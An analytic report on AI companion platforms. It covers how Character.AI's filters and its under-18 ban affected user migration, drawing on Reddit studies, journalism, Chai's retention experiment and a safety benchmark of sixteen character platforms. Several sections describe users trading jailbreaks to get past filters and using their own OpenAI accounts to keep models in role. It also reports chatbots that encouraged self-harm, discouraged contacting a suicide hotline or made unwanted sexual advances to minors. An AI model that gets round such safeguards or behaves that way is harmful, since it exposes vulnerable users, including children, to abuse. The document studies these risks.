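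Of the popular descriptions, 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user, from a marriage to a secret crush, compared with 51% of the random ones. Among the popular descriptions, 26% gave one side power over the other, and 22% involved violence or abuse. These figures show what the creators intended, and the chats may have gone differently. Still, a filter on sex and violence affects the most common use of the site.

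Reddit users complained about both too much filtering and too little. A small group was annoyed or upset that characters turned sexual or romantic without encouragement. One user complimented a character once, and it proposed marriage. Another posted a screenshot of a character describing coercive sex and warned readers who, like the poster, found such descriptions triggering.

Frustration at too little sexual content was "far more common". Users described replies that broke off midway or just as a scene was reaching its climax, and said the filter blocked cuddling and kissing. Some said that once-adventurous characters had become passive. They were also puzzled that characters could still insult people over their gender or abilities.

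The researchers based "far more common" on their reading of the posts, not on a count, because they were coding for the range of experiences rather than their frequency. Kieserman and colleagues had also selected 830 of the posts because they were about self-described addiction. Reddit's research interface did not provide the latest seven months of posts, so the sample stops around the end of 2024, before Anand promised a lighter filter. As with the Sora comments, the sample excludes users who did not post.

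The two kinds of complaint show that the filter was inaccurate as well as strict. It blocked scenes that adults wanted and let through some that upset people. A separate check on the descriptions creators write for characters was also inconsistent. The researchers reported a public character described as a "pedophile", and it was still there several months later. Users who stayed and complied still encountered some harmful content, which a fair comparison with another service has to count.

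Kieserman and colleagues suggest that if Character.AI restricted its model much further, users "may turn to alternative, less regulated platforms". This is a conjecture based on how much people wanted intimate role play and how frustrated they were. The researchers didn't follow anyone off the site. They had a category for posts about moving elsewhere, which covered the names of other platforms and tools that users had built to help with the move, but they don't report how many posts it contained.

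### Moving between companion apps

A second study of Reddit comes closer to observing users move between platforms. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026) filtered 1.38 million posts from 60 communities to those in which the poster disclosed their own romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot. That left 3,292 posts by 2,817 authors, written between July 2017 and August 2025. The researchers used software to group the posts by subject, then read samples from each group and settled on 28 topics.

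About a quarter of the posts (847) were about how companies run their platforms. Of these, 169 were mainly complaints about filters and policies, 137 were about missing features and migration, and 123 were about alternative apps. People who recommended an alternative mostly praised its erotic freedom and looser moderation. Several posters had left an app because they couldn't understand its changes or reach anyone at the company, but they hadn't given up intimate chatbots.

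The way the researchers chose the posts favours that last result, because nearly all came from forums for users of companion apps, where someone who has stopped using chatbots has little reason to post. A few people did write about quitting, including one who said they were "almost free" after once spending whole days on Character.AI.

The data also can't be used to follow individuals, since 91% of the authors appear only once. About 264 posted more than once, and about 73 of those posted in more than one community. Even these 73 may not have changed apps, because several of the communities discuss the same app.

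The migration topic isn't only about filters either. In Chang and colleagues' example, a user prefers the app Paradot to Replika because Paradot's avatar starts a chat when the user opens the app. The names of some forums are clearer evidence of migration. ReplikaRefuge first appears in the sample in February 2023, the month when Replika removed erotic roleplay, and CharacterAIrunaways first appears in October 2024. But the sample has only 7 posts from ReplikaRefuge and 21 from CharacterAIrunaways, compared with 1,074 from the main Character.AI forum.

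The odds that a post was about platform governance rose by about 36% a year, while happy posts about the relationship itself became rarer. Tighter filters could explain this, but so could a change in the mix of forums. The sample contained a single Replika forum in 2017 and included the Character.AI forums only from October 2022.

In one post, a user who thought Character.AI imperfect described trying Chai, a rival app. The first character there claimed to be a paedophile and did things the user didn't want to describe. Shocked, the user asked the forum for a different alternative instead of going back to Character.AI. One post doesn't show how often this happens, but a count of departures from Character.AI would miss both the user's bad experience on Chai and the search for another app.

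### When jailbreaking delays a departure

A user who can get past a filter has less reason to leave. The posts that Kieserman and colleagues read are good evidence that many Character.AI users could get past its filter. They asked one another for jailbreak advice, reported what they had tried, and posted the results, which others praised. Some described explicit scenes with their characters without mentioning any trouble with the filter.

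The company counts users who jailbreak the filter as retained. In the formula for net exposure, they belong to the share j, and their exposure h_j may be close to what it was before the filter. If the company then blocks the jailbreak, they have to comply, quit or move to another service. Exposure falls among those who comply or quit, but rises among those who move to a service with worse content than they were getting through the jailbreak.

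Jailbreaks also stop working, and each replacement takes effort. 404 Media called them "a patchwork solution". A user in Chang and colleagues' sample of posts had been able to have sex with a character the month before and now couldn't kiss her neck. According to an undated petition, *Remove the "Timeout" Feature on Character.ai*, users who trigger the filter badly enough lose access to their characters for 24 hours, even on a first offence. This is one user's account, but if it is accurate, a failed jailbreak could lock a user out for a day.

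A simple calculation shows why a steady rise in effort could lead to a sudden departure. Suppose that moving costs a user S hours once, to find a new service, learn it and rebuild favourite characters, and that jailbreaking costs k hours every week. For someone who expects to go on chatting for T more weeks, moving saves time if

k × T > S

Suppose moving to another platform takes 6 hours (S) and using a jailbreak takes half an hour a week (k); both figures are invented. The user would recover the time spent moving after 12 weeks, so a user who thinks only a month ahead will stay. If the company fixes the jailbreak and its replacement takes two hours a week, the same user would recover that time after three weeks and will leave. The fix that prompts the user to leave may be no bigger than the earlier ones.

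The link between jailbreaking and leaving is an inference, because none of these sources tracks users from one to the other. Users report that getting around the filter takes more and more effort, and reporters describe people who move between platforms, but nobody has measured whether the effort causes the moves. Some users react less drastically. One told 404 Media that the filter was boring rather than upsetting, and that they sometimes closed the app when the filter kept interrupting.

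The forums where people trade jailbreaks probably also make it easier to switch services. A user who asks for help with a blocked scene reaches people with the same complaint, some of whom already know another service. Kieserman and colleagues' category for migration posts and the recommendations that Chang and colleagues found are both evidence of this exchange. In the calculation, a list of alternatives or a tool for moving a character lowers S. In 2024 S could still be high, since sites such as Chub AI tended to require more technical skill than Character.AI, according to 404 Media.

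### Chub AI and Janitor AI

Some of the first platforms that users moved to also depended on jailbreaks. They offered characters without Character.AI's rules, but they generated the text with mainstream models that refused requests for sexual content elsewhere.

Chub AI began as a response to Character.AI's filter. Its founder, who uses the name Lore, told Weiss and Sternlicht that he built the site because Character.AI wouldn't "allow certain things". When it opened in March 2023, it was mainly a catalogue of characters. To talk to one, users typically connected it to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic through their own account and used jailbreaks to keep the model in the role. Character makers who spoke to 404 Media preferred these models because they wrote better. One said that running open-weight models on a user's own computer took ten times the effort.

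Janitor AI, a similar site, opened on June 1, 2023, and ran on OpenAI's models. According to Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends* (2023), it reached a million users in 17 days and about three million by September. These figures come from the founder and don't show how many users came from Character.AI. One user who spoke to Semafor had come from role-playing games after seeing the site on TikTok. The growth shows a large demand for sexual role play, but some of that demand was new rather than migration from Character.AI.

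In July, OpenAI sent Janitor AI a cease-and-desist letter and cut off its access. Users of the site then faced the same choices as users of a filtered chatbot. Some went without and mourned their characters on Reddit for months. Others paid for OpenAI accounts and connected them to the site, which cost up to 12 cents for 750 words and risked a ban with each use. One woman had already lost an account and thought she could replace the next one for less than a dollar.

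The bans also affected people who hardly used the site. In the OpenAI forum thread *Janitor ai account terminated*, one user said they had only talked to a sexual character as a joke among friends. Another argued that a site that makes its customers bring their own access shifts the risk of losing that access onto them.

Janitor AI's founder, Jan Zoltkowski, meanwhile began building his own model from an open one. He told Semafor that he was training it on the best of users' past conversations on the site, hoping to match GPT-4. Many of those conversations must have been with OpenAI's models, which had powered the site until July. Jailbroken access therefore gave Janitor AI an audience and some of the training material for a replacement that OpenAI couldn't switch off.

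Chub AI made the same change in July 2023, when it launched a chat service built on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, with subscriptions from $5 a month. By January 2024 its revenue was more than $1 million a year, according to its founder. It openly recruited people whom OpenAI had turned away, with a homepage that read "Banned from OpenAI?" and offered uncensored alternatives. The founders of eight such services, including Chub AI and Janitor AI, told Weiss and Sternlicht that they used or had used Meta's models. A technology chief at another company described the earlier period as "playing Whac-a-Mole with OpenAI".

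Some of the material on the sites users moved to was far worse than anything Character.AI's filter blocked by mistake. Weiss and Sternlicht reported that Chub AI had more than 500 scenarios offering sexual role play with children, and that these were the most popular scenarios on the site. Lore said that he moderated the pictures heavily but not the text. Janitor AI's rules forbade sexual content about minors, and its users praised its moderators, but the reporters listed it among the sites where such role play was easy to start. The reporters' findings cover one period and don't show how often an ordinary user encountered such material. A later safety test measured how often Janitor AI and similar sites gave unsafe answers.

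It is hard to say whether OpenAI reduced harm when it cut these sites off. Sexual chat became harder to find, and some users gave up or spent months without their characters. Some told Semafor that they had trouble finding a substitute, partly because the sites that allowed sexual chat were sometimes full of characters made to resemble underage girls. The substitutes' lower quality was also an obstacle, but it has become less of one as open-weight models have improved. The users who continued moved to services with less outside control. OpenAI could at least ban a customer who kept breaking its rules. Meta's licence for Llama 2 also prohibited the sexual exploitation of children, and Meta could revoke it, but a spokesperson gave the Fortune reporters no example of the company acting against anyone.

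### Chai's experiment with moderation

Chai tested on its own platform whether an app keeps fewer users with a filter than without one. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) reports that some moderation was associated with better retention, which suggests that filters don't mainly drive users away.

The company divided new users into groups, gave each group one of five systems, and counted how many people came back 30 days after signing up. All five systems started from a publicly available version of GPT-J, a small open-weight model, with extra training on novels and other literature. The company trained two of them further on edits that users had made to the model's replies, and these edits often contained unsafe language. It trained a third only on the edits that a moderation tool classified as safe. The researchers ran 10,000 replies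 from each system through an automatic classifier, which estimated the probability that each reply was unsafe. The safety score is one minus the average of these probabilities.

| System | Safety score | Users returning after 30 days, compared with the basic model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 50.5% | – |
| Further trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on safe user edits only | 70.2% | +20.6% |
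| Then trained on all user edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| All user edits, plus a moderation layer | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because the model is the same and only the moderation layer differs. The layer rejected messages that it classified as unsafe. About 5% more users came back with the layer than without it (1.345 / 1.276 = 1.054), which suggests that people can prefer a service that rejects some of their messages.

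Other rows of the table show the opposite. The model trained on all user edits kept about 6% more users than the one trained only on the safe edits, although it was much less safe. Lu and colleagues conclude that retention peaks at a safety score between 62.2% and 70.2%, but they base that estimate on very few systems, which differ in training as well as safety. The paper gives no group sizes or margins of error, so differences of 5% or 6% could be partly due to chance.

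All the authors worked for Chai, which had a commercial interest in showing that safety and growth go together. The experiment also used GPT-J, which wrote far less convincingly than current models, so a user in 2023 may have left because the chat was incoherent, regardless of the filter. Lu and colleagues did not test a rule against sexual content separately from rules against hate or violence.

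The choice of new users matters most for the question of migration, because they had no existing character to lose and no memory of a time when the app allowed more. The experiment therefore can't show how people react when a company takes away something they have used for a year, as Character.AI's users believed had happened to them. It also recorded only whether people came back to Chai. Those who didn't may have gone to a stricter app, a looser one or none.

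Even so, the result fits other evidence that people want some limits. Janitor AI's users had chosen a site for sexual role play, but several told Semafor that they liked its bans on hate speech and on content about minors. Character.AI had roughly 20 million monthly users in mid-2024, according to a figure that a venture capitalist posted and 404 Media repeated. The site had been open for nearly two years by then, and users had complained about the filter for most of that time. It might have grown faster without the filter, but millions of people evidently tolerated it or didn't mind it.

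## Character.AI's ban on under-18s and where teenagers went

Character.AI's filter on sexual content still allowed teenagers to use the service. In November 2025 the company went much further and stopped everyone under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Unlike the filter, this restriction had an announced date and applied to a whole group of users. These teenagers could give up chatting, lie about their age or move to another service. Reporters found small services trying to recruit them, but the reporting doesn't show how many moved.

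### The lawsuits and the announcement

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She argued that his months of intimate conversations with the site's characters amounted to grooming and sexual abuse, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026). The case later settled. Two families in Texas also sued the company, over children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot had encouraged one of the children to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025).

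The site accepted users from the age of 13, or 16 in Europe, and some of its characters were unsuitable for teenagers. Shortly after Garcia sued, Dupré's publication, Futurism, found many characters devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged the reporters from contacting a suicide hotline. BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* describes a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter who had claimed to be a child. Any service that teenagers moved to therefore has to be compared with Character.AI as it was before the ban, when it was already dangerous for some of them.

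Character.AI announced the ban on October 29, 2025. By then it faced several lawsuits, and the US Federal Trade Commission was examining how seven companies' chatbots affect children. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company mentioned questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", a concern that better filters can't resolve. Matt Navarra, a social media expert, told BBC News that the way chatbots mimic real relationships was a bigger problem than occasional lapses in content.

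Character.AI gave teenagers four weeks' notice, while Replika's users had received no warning. The company first limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day, with further cuts to follow, and ended open-ended chat for them on November 25, a date that eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also gives. Even so, Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Fortune that Character.AI hadn't addressed the possible psychological impact on young users who had become dependent. Her concern is reasonable given the distress that followed Replika's change.

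### Age checks and substitutes

Character.AI used its own model to find users under 18. Futurism reports that the model analysed users' chats, and EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that it also used the type of character they chose. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company combined the model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity checking service.

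ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform*, a guide from an American parents' organisation, reported after the ban that the company had checked children's existing accounts but did not check new accounts whose owners claimed to be adults. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, also warned that users only had to enter a date of birth, which they could easily fake. The age model might still have caught a returning teenager later, but presumably only after it had some chats to analyse.

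A teenager who came back this way also lost the protections meant for minors. ParentsTogether warned that adult accounts had very few safety measures to protect a child's mental health. Such a teenager might be worse off than before the ban, and a count of users who moved to other platforms would not include them because they were still on the site.

Teenagers who gave their real age could reread old chats and make images and videos. They could also play Stories, a choose-your-own-adventure feature with AI-generated pictures and voices. Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, told BBC News that the new features would be "far safer" than an open-ended chatbot. That is plausible, though ParentsTogether found that in some Stories, cartoon characters acted out disturbing or inappropriate scenarios.

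In the formula for net exposure, users who lie about their age take the place of jailbreakers. Take the earlier invented figures, with exposure of 0.40 before the restriction and 0.65 for those who move, and let e be the share who lie and carry on as before. Suppose that the rest, who quit or keep to Stories, encounter nothing harmful. Then

H = 0.40e + 0.65m

If no teenagers lie about their age, the ban lowers total exposure as long as fewer than 62% of them move to unfiltered platforms. The limit for the filter in the first example was 50%, so a ban can lower exposure despite somewhat more migration. If 20% lie, the ban's limit drops to 49%. But a ban probably also causes more migration than a filter, because teenagers who only wanted someone to talk to lose access along with those who wanted sexual role play.

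### Small developers recruit on Reddit and Discord

*Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened after the ban. The Bureau's reporters reviewed dozens of companion and role-play sites and spoke to four developers. They found that teenagers filled Reddit threads with pleas for alternatives and that developers of small sites tried to attract them.

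Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026, said people were leaving Character.AI and added, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it". He described HereHaven's core users as "16 to 25, give or take", a range that includes minors of an age Character.AI had just banned.

Minh Luong, a developer in London, built OpenCharacter and said users came "almost immediately" from Character.AI communities. He gained the first 10,000 users by commenting by hand on a few Reddit posts and paying a handful of TikTok influencers. He ran the site alone until he sold it to an undisclosed buyer. He puts the number of users at 100,000.

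Other sites are tiny. Noé Campo built Seewa AI in Paris in three weeks and launched it in March 2026. When he spoke to the Bureau, it had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month. Campo promoted it on Discord servers and on Reddit, where he worked from a list of more than 40 pages. He had also set up automated emails, based on each user's last conversation, to people who had been silent for several days. One sample message was "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

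Many of the sites asked for no verifiable proof of age, and often users only had to tick a box. Weak checks aren't confined to small sites. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) examined the 17 companion services most popular in the UK and found weak age checks at 15 of the 16 that had published terms or privacy policies. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI from Romania with his wife, had raised its declared minimum age from 13 to 16, but he told the Bureau that stronger verification would only drive users away. The platforms that took in Character.AI's users can therefore lose them in the same way.

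### What teenagers could find there

Some of the characters the Bureau found were built around self-harm, incest, bullying or coercion. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Another was an uncle who promised to love the user in a "twisted and forbidden way". The Bureau doesn't report how common such characters were or how many teenagers talked to them. Character.AI had also hosted characters devoted to suicide, so these examples alone don't prove that a typical teenager encountered worse material after moving.

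The technology gives more reason for concern. OpenCharacter let users connect their own choice of models, including open-weight models without safety training, which Luong said would "pretty much say anything". On a site like that, the model won't refuse to play a disturbing character. Small sites also have few people to notice when a user is in trouble; at AICHIKI, Fancsiki and his wife read the flagged conversations themselves.

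Privacy is another risk, which a count of harmful replies does not measure. Campo could read everything on Seewa AI, although the site told users that it encrypted every conversation and that what they said stayed between them and their companion. Users had also uploaded photos, about a third of which the site had tagged as "intimate". Campo told the Bureau that he needed to encrypt everything as soon as possible. His moderation tool had flagged one conversation, out of thousands, as possible child sexual abuse material, though the Bureau did not verify this.

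Luong, too, had read many of OpenCharacter's chats and called people's use of the site "quite disturbing". He said most were romantic or sexual role play and the users skewed young, though the site didn't collect ages. Character.AI's staff and software could also examine chats, as its age model did. But a teenager who moved to one of these sites might be confiding in a single stranger, with no privacy team or outside scrutiny to restrain that person.

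The Bureau's evidence suggests that the average user spent less time on OpenCharacter than on Character.AI. Luong put OpenCharacter's average at about 30 minutes a day, while Character.AI had reported 75 minutes. If the two companies measured this in a similar way, which isn't certain, the assumption that people who move spend longer on the new service doesn't hold here. The heaviest users would still be a worry, because Luong put the average for the top 1% at three to four hours a day.

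All the figures for these sites come from their developers, who have an interest in looking successful, and the four who agreed to talk may not be typical. Still, several volunteered unflattering facts, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible. The inquiry is strong evidence that services recruited Character.AI's users and had weak protections, but much weaker evidence of how many teenagers moved to them.

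### How many moved

SiliconANGLE reported that the ban would remove about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, or 2 million people. If all of OpenCharacter's 100,000 users were banned teenagers, they would make up 5% of that group. Many were presumably adults, and some may have joined before the ban, since the Bureau doesn't say when the site grew. But OpenCharacter was only one of dozens of small sites, and other banned users went to large uncensored platforms, for which the Bureau gives no numbers. The share of banned users who migrated could therefore be well below or well above 5%.

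The figure of 2 million is uncertain, since many teenagers may have registered as adults. Minors were certainly common among the site's keenest users. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) analysed 4,172 introductions posted by users on Character.AI's official Discord server. Half of the posters gave an age from 13 to 17, and of those who gave any age, about three quarters were under 18. A chat server attracts the most engaged users, who had the most to lose from a ban, so these proportions can't be applied to the whole site.

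Figures for Character.AI's total audience are too coarse to show where its teenagers went. In an October 2026 court filing, American states still cited more than 20 million monthly users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If that figure was current, either the site had replaced the teenagers it lost or they had returned as adults. But the states were at least as likely to be repeating an old number.

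The Bureau also cites an estimate that people in the UK make 46 to 91 million visits a month to 110 companion sites. It links this estimate to work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, but it comes from the paper by Qian and colleagues, four researchers at British universities. They used estimates from the web analytics firm Similarweb for January to March 2025, at least eight months before the ban.

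Most of those visits weren't to specialised companion sites. The 110 services include seven general assistants, among them ChatGPT and Claude, and the researchers counted part of the assistants' traffic as companionship. They estimated that share from two studies of chatbot use with very different results, so the total has a wide range. Romantic and sexual sites had 5.2 million UK visits a month, which Qian and colleagues give as 44% of the market. That percentage fits only if the market excludes general assistants, and it implies about 12 million monthly visits to all the specialised sites. The estimate also covers mobile apps poorly and counts visits rather than people.

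According to the paper, UK visits to the larger mixed-use companion sites, a group that includes Character.AI, were already growing by 24.6% a month in early 2025. At that rate, visits would grow almost sixfold in eight months (1.246⁸ = 5.8), even without a ban. Anyone attributing a jump in a rival's traffic after November 2025 to banned teenagers would first have to compare it with that trend.

Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), published about four weeks after the ban, found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK had tried an AI companion, but it did not survey under-18s. None of these figures shows how many teenagers moved to another platform and how many quit.

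### Teenagers who may have wanted to stop

Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research firm Graphika, told the Bureau that "you can't legislate demand out of people's habits." She said some users form communities where they teach each other to build chatbots without safeguards. She is surely right about the most determined users, but some teenagers didn't want their chatbot habit.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to be by people aged 13 to 17. The posts described chatbots as a source of comfort and a way to rehearse relationships, but also described emotional dependence and disruption to school and social life. Users felt guilt, grief or a sense of obligation even though they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers recommend technical and emotional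 support for people who want to leave.

A ban could end a habit that a teenager in that position hadn't managed to quit through willpower. Kieserman and colleagues had found hundreds of posts about self-described addiction to Character.AI well before the ban, so the wish to stop wasn't rare. But Namvarpour and colleagues searched for signs of attachment and overuse and reported themes rather than counts, so their results can't show what share of teenagers felt this way. They also don't say how many welcomed the ban or how many quit because of it.

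In March 2025, about 4,000 people on the Discord server answered a poll about the youngest age at which someone should use Character.AI unsupervised. According to Blake and colleagues, 56.9% chose 17, the highest age in the reported results, and only 6% chose 13, the site's actual minimum in most countries. A community full of minors thus seemed to favour a much stricter limit than the company's. Some older users may have wanted a higher limit because they blamed the presence of children for filters that also restricted them. A limit of 17 would still have admitted 17-year-olds, whom Character.AI banned.

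### What the ban took away

Blake and colleagues' study shows what teenagers had been doing on Character.AI before the ban. They collected their data between December 2024 and March 2025, too early to record reactions to it. Of 2,110 users under 18, 59% said they had created at least one character. Many used a character as a narrator for a whole cast, and some developed ideas for fiction they published on Wattpad, a site for amateur writers. One teenager's original character grew into a three-book story.

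Others wanted reassurance and turned to "comfort bots" after a breakup, during a period or before a test, often basing them on characters from books and games they loved. In their introductions, 15% of those aged 13 to 17 mentioned a mental health concern. The researchers are cautious about saying whether this comfort helps or delays proper care. Stories could replace some of the adventure, but branching plots are a poor substitute for a familiar character who replies in the middle of the night.

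The same teenagers also complained about harm that the ban would have ended. Adult characters made sexual advances to the underage characters that users were playing. One user described a foster father character who kept touching a 16-year-old persona that had come to him for comfort. Others said they wanted to play siblings, but the chatbot kept making the story romantic. Meanwhile, the filter interrupted scenes such as a dragon attacking a village. These accounts come from only 148 posts, but they are specific and agree with the complaints Kieserman and colleagues found.

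These users hadn't asked for the sexual content, which supports the friction side of the dispute. But teenagers who look elsewhere for comfort or adventure may have to choose from sites where most chats are romantic or sexual, as Luong said they were on OpenCharacter. The harm to these teenagers after they move depends more on which service reaches them first than on what they want.

### Bankruptcy and sale

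Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, less than a year after the ban. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The figures come from 404 Media's report of a court declaration by the new chief executive, Colin Adams. The ban may have reduced the company's income, but even before it, computing alone cost nearly twice the company's best monthly revenue. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that a company can't survive without minors.

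On December 2, 2026, the company announced a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid over $32 million for the platform and plans to keep it running. A court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. The sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Teenagers who kept an account to reread their old chats will presumably lose those chats unless they export them first.

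Teenagers who registered as adults will probably have their accounts and chats transferred with everyone else's, unless the age checks have caught them. State attorneys general had asked that any sale address child safety, age checks and privacy. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions on user data and that the draft contract contained none of them.

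## A safety test of sixteen character platforms

The harm from migration depends on how much worse the new platform is than the one people left. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, which Wei, Zhang and Tyson presented at a security conference in February 2026, was the first large comparison. They put the same 5,000 questions to 16 character platforms and ten general-purpose models. On average, the character platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, and the general-purpose models to 17.7%.

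### How the test worked

The researchers ranked the services in the AI character category of toolify.ai, an index of AI services, by monthly visitors and picked 16 of the most popular. They left out Replika and similar apps, in which each user has one private companion. Character.AI and Janitor AI each had more than 100 million visits a month, while the smallest site, Botify AI, had about 508,000.

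The questions came from *SALAD-Bench* (2024), a collection for testing language models with its own automated judge. They cover 16 kinds of harm, such as toxic language, adult content, fraud, security threats and manipulation. Wei and colleagues chose the collection's harder questions because these reveal weaknesses better.

On each platform, the researchers tested the 100 most popular characters and 100 others chosen at random from the default listing. They shuffled the questions into 100 lists of 50 and gave each popular character one list, then reshuffled the questions and did the same for the random characters. Each platform's characters therefore answered the full set twice, and the whole test covered 3,200 characters and 160,000 questions. The researchers started a new chat for each question and asked it twice in a row, because some sites cut long answers short and some characters always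 open with the same line. They judged the two replies together.

A language model judges each answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counts as unsafe. A platform's score is the share of questions that got an unsafe answer. The researchers didn't count adult content against a platform if it allowed the character to produce it.

To check the judge, the researchers rated 500 answers themselves. The accuracy figures they report imply that they considered 276 of these unsafe, while the judge flagged 286. It wrongly flagged 42 of the 224 safe answers (19%) and missed 32 unsafe ones, so its errors nearly cancelled out in the total. They wouldn't cancel out for the general models, most of whose answers were safe. If the judge wrongly flagged those models' safe answers at the same rate, these errors alone could account for their 17.7% unsafe rate, and the real gap would be wider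 than reported.

### Every platform scored worse than every general model

The general models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 4. All ten scored below 0.25. The platforms' scores ranged from just under 0.39 to 0.80.

| Order, least safe first | Platform | Monthly visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (score 0.80) | Joyland | 6.4 million |
| 2 | CrushOn.AI | 16.2 million |
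| 3 | Dream Companion | 1.2 million |
| 4 | SpicyChat | 34.4 million |
| 5 | Chub AI | 10.6 million |
| 6 | CraveU AI | 772,000 |
| 7 | rprp.ai | 800,000 |
| 8 | NSFWLover | 1.4 million |
| 9 | GirlfriendGPT | 4.7 million |
| 10 | Janitor AI | 102.8 million |
| 11 | Dopple.ai | 800,000 |
| 12 | Talkie | 4.9 million |
| 13 | PolyBuzz | 19.1 million |
| 14 | Character.AI | over 100 million |
| 15 | Botify AI | 508,000 |
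| 16 (score just under 0.39) | LoveScape | 17.2 million |

The platforms did worst on security threats, manipulation and illegal activities, where the median platform answered about 80% of the questions unsafely. They differed most from general models on questions that invite prejudice or false beliefs. General models almost never answered these unsafely, but the median platform did about 60% of the time.

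Refusals account for few of the platforms' safe answers. Among general models, refusals made up as much as 40% of safe answers, the figure for Microsoft's Phi-4. The share was much lower for most platforms, although Janitor AI's was 28%. Character.AI and LoveScape, two of the three safest platforms, had some of the lowest refusal rates, so their characters must usually have avoided harm in some other way, perhaps by changing the subject. The researchers identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot" and by messages that the platform had blocked, so they would have missed refusals that characters made in their own voice.

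Filters on adult content often failed. Character.AI and Talkie forbid it for all characters, and nine other platforms forbid it for some. Characters meant to avoid adult content still gave unsafe answers to an average of 46% of the questions about it. This agrees with the complaints about unwanted sexual replies that Kieserman's and Blake's teams collected on Character.AI, although a test question about sex invites such replies more strongly than a compliment does.

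### Popular characters and adult characters

Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. If popularity made no difference, popular characters would be less safe on 13 or more platforms only about 1% of the time. The difference in average scores was at most 0.1. A platform's overall score weights popular and random characters equally, but users spend more time with popular ones, so the score slightly understates how unsafe the platform is for a typical user.

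Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make characters less appealing, which would give platforms little reason to adopt them. The correlation doesn't establish this, because users may like bold or domineering characters for their personality, and such characters may also answer more questions unsafely. And in Chai's experiment, retention was slightly better with a moderation layer than without one.

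Nine platforms had both adult characters and characters that were meant to avoid adult content. The adult characters scored worse on all nine, and significantly worse on five, including Janitor AI and SpicyChat. The test didn't penalize adult content, so the difference must come from other kinds of harm. The researchers suspect that adapting a model for sexual role play weakens its other protections. Creators of adult characters may also make them crueller. Either way, someone who leaves a filtered service only for erotic role play may also get a chatbot that is more likely to help with a crime.

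A character's role and temperament mattered too. Villains, criminals and sex workers scored more than 0.15 above their platform's average, and cruel or corrupt characters about 0.13 above it. Humble or diplomatic characters scored about 0.10 below. The researchers used such traits to build a program that identifies the less safe characters. Its F1 score, which combines how many of them it finds with how often it is right, was 0.81, but the test left out characters with middling scores. A platform could use a program like this to put warnings only on particular characters, which would give users less reason to leave than a stricter filter across the whole platform.

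### Leaving Character.AI is a smaller step than leaving ChatGPT

Character.AI was the third-safest platform in the test, but it was far less safe than the general assistants. Wei and colleagues show its score only in a chart. The score can't be lower than LoveScape's, so it is at least about 0.39, which is more than 1.5 times the worst general model's score.

A user who moves from an average general model to an average character platform goes from 17.7% unsafe answers to 65.1%, almost four times as many. For a user who leaves Character.AI for an average character platform, the rate rises by at most two thirds (0.651 / 0.39 = 1.67), and it may fall if they choose LoveScape or Botify AI instead. The test didn't include the tiny sites that recruited Character.AI's teenagers.

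In the formula for net exposure, the higher the starting value h_0, the more users can migrate before a restriction stops reducing exposure. Suppose that a service shuts out a group of users, who either move to an average character platform or give up chatbots. If the test scores stood for real exposure, shutting users out of a general assistant would stop helping once more than 27% of them moved (0.177 / 0.651). For Character.AI, the limit would be at least 60%. These figures are only illustrative, because the 5,000 test questions are not a sample of people's daily chats, but it is clear that the limit is higher for Character.AI than for ChatGPT.

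### Hard questions, fictional villains and older models

The 65.1% is a failure rate on deliberately difficult questions, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of ordinary replies on these sites are unsafe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of such tests, divides risk into the probability of a violation and its severity. The score measures only the probability, so an insult counts as much as a workable plan for a robbery.

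Fiction also makes the replies harder to judge. A villain who threatens the hero may be exactly what the user wanted, and Wei and colleagues write that a world of inoffensive characters "would lack depth". The judge rates a reply as an answer to a question, so it may treat a line of dialogue as advice, though usable instructions for fraud work just as well when a fictional character gives them. But villains can't account for most of the gap. Even the mildest personality types scored only about 0.10 below their platform's average, so on a typical platform they would still score around 0.55.

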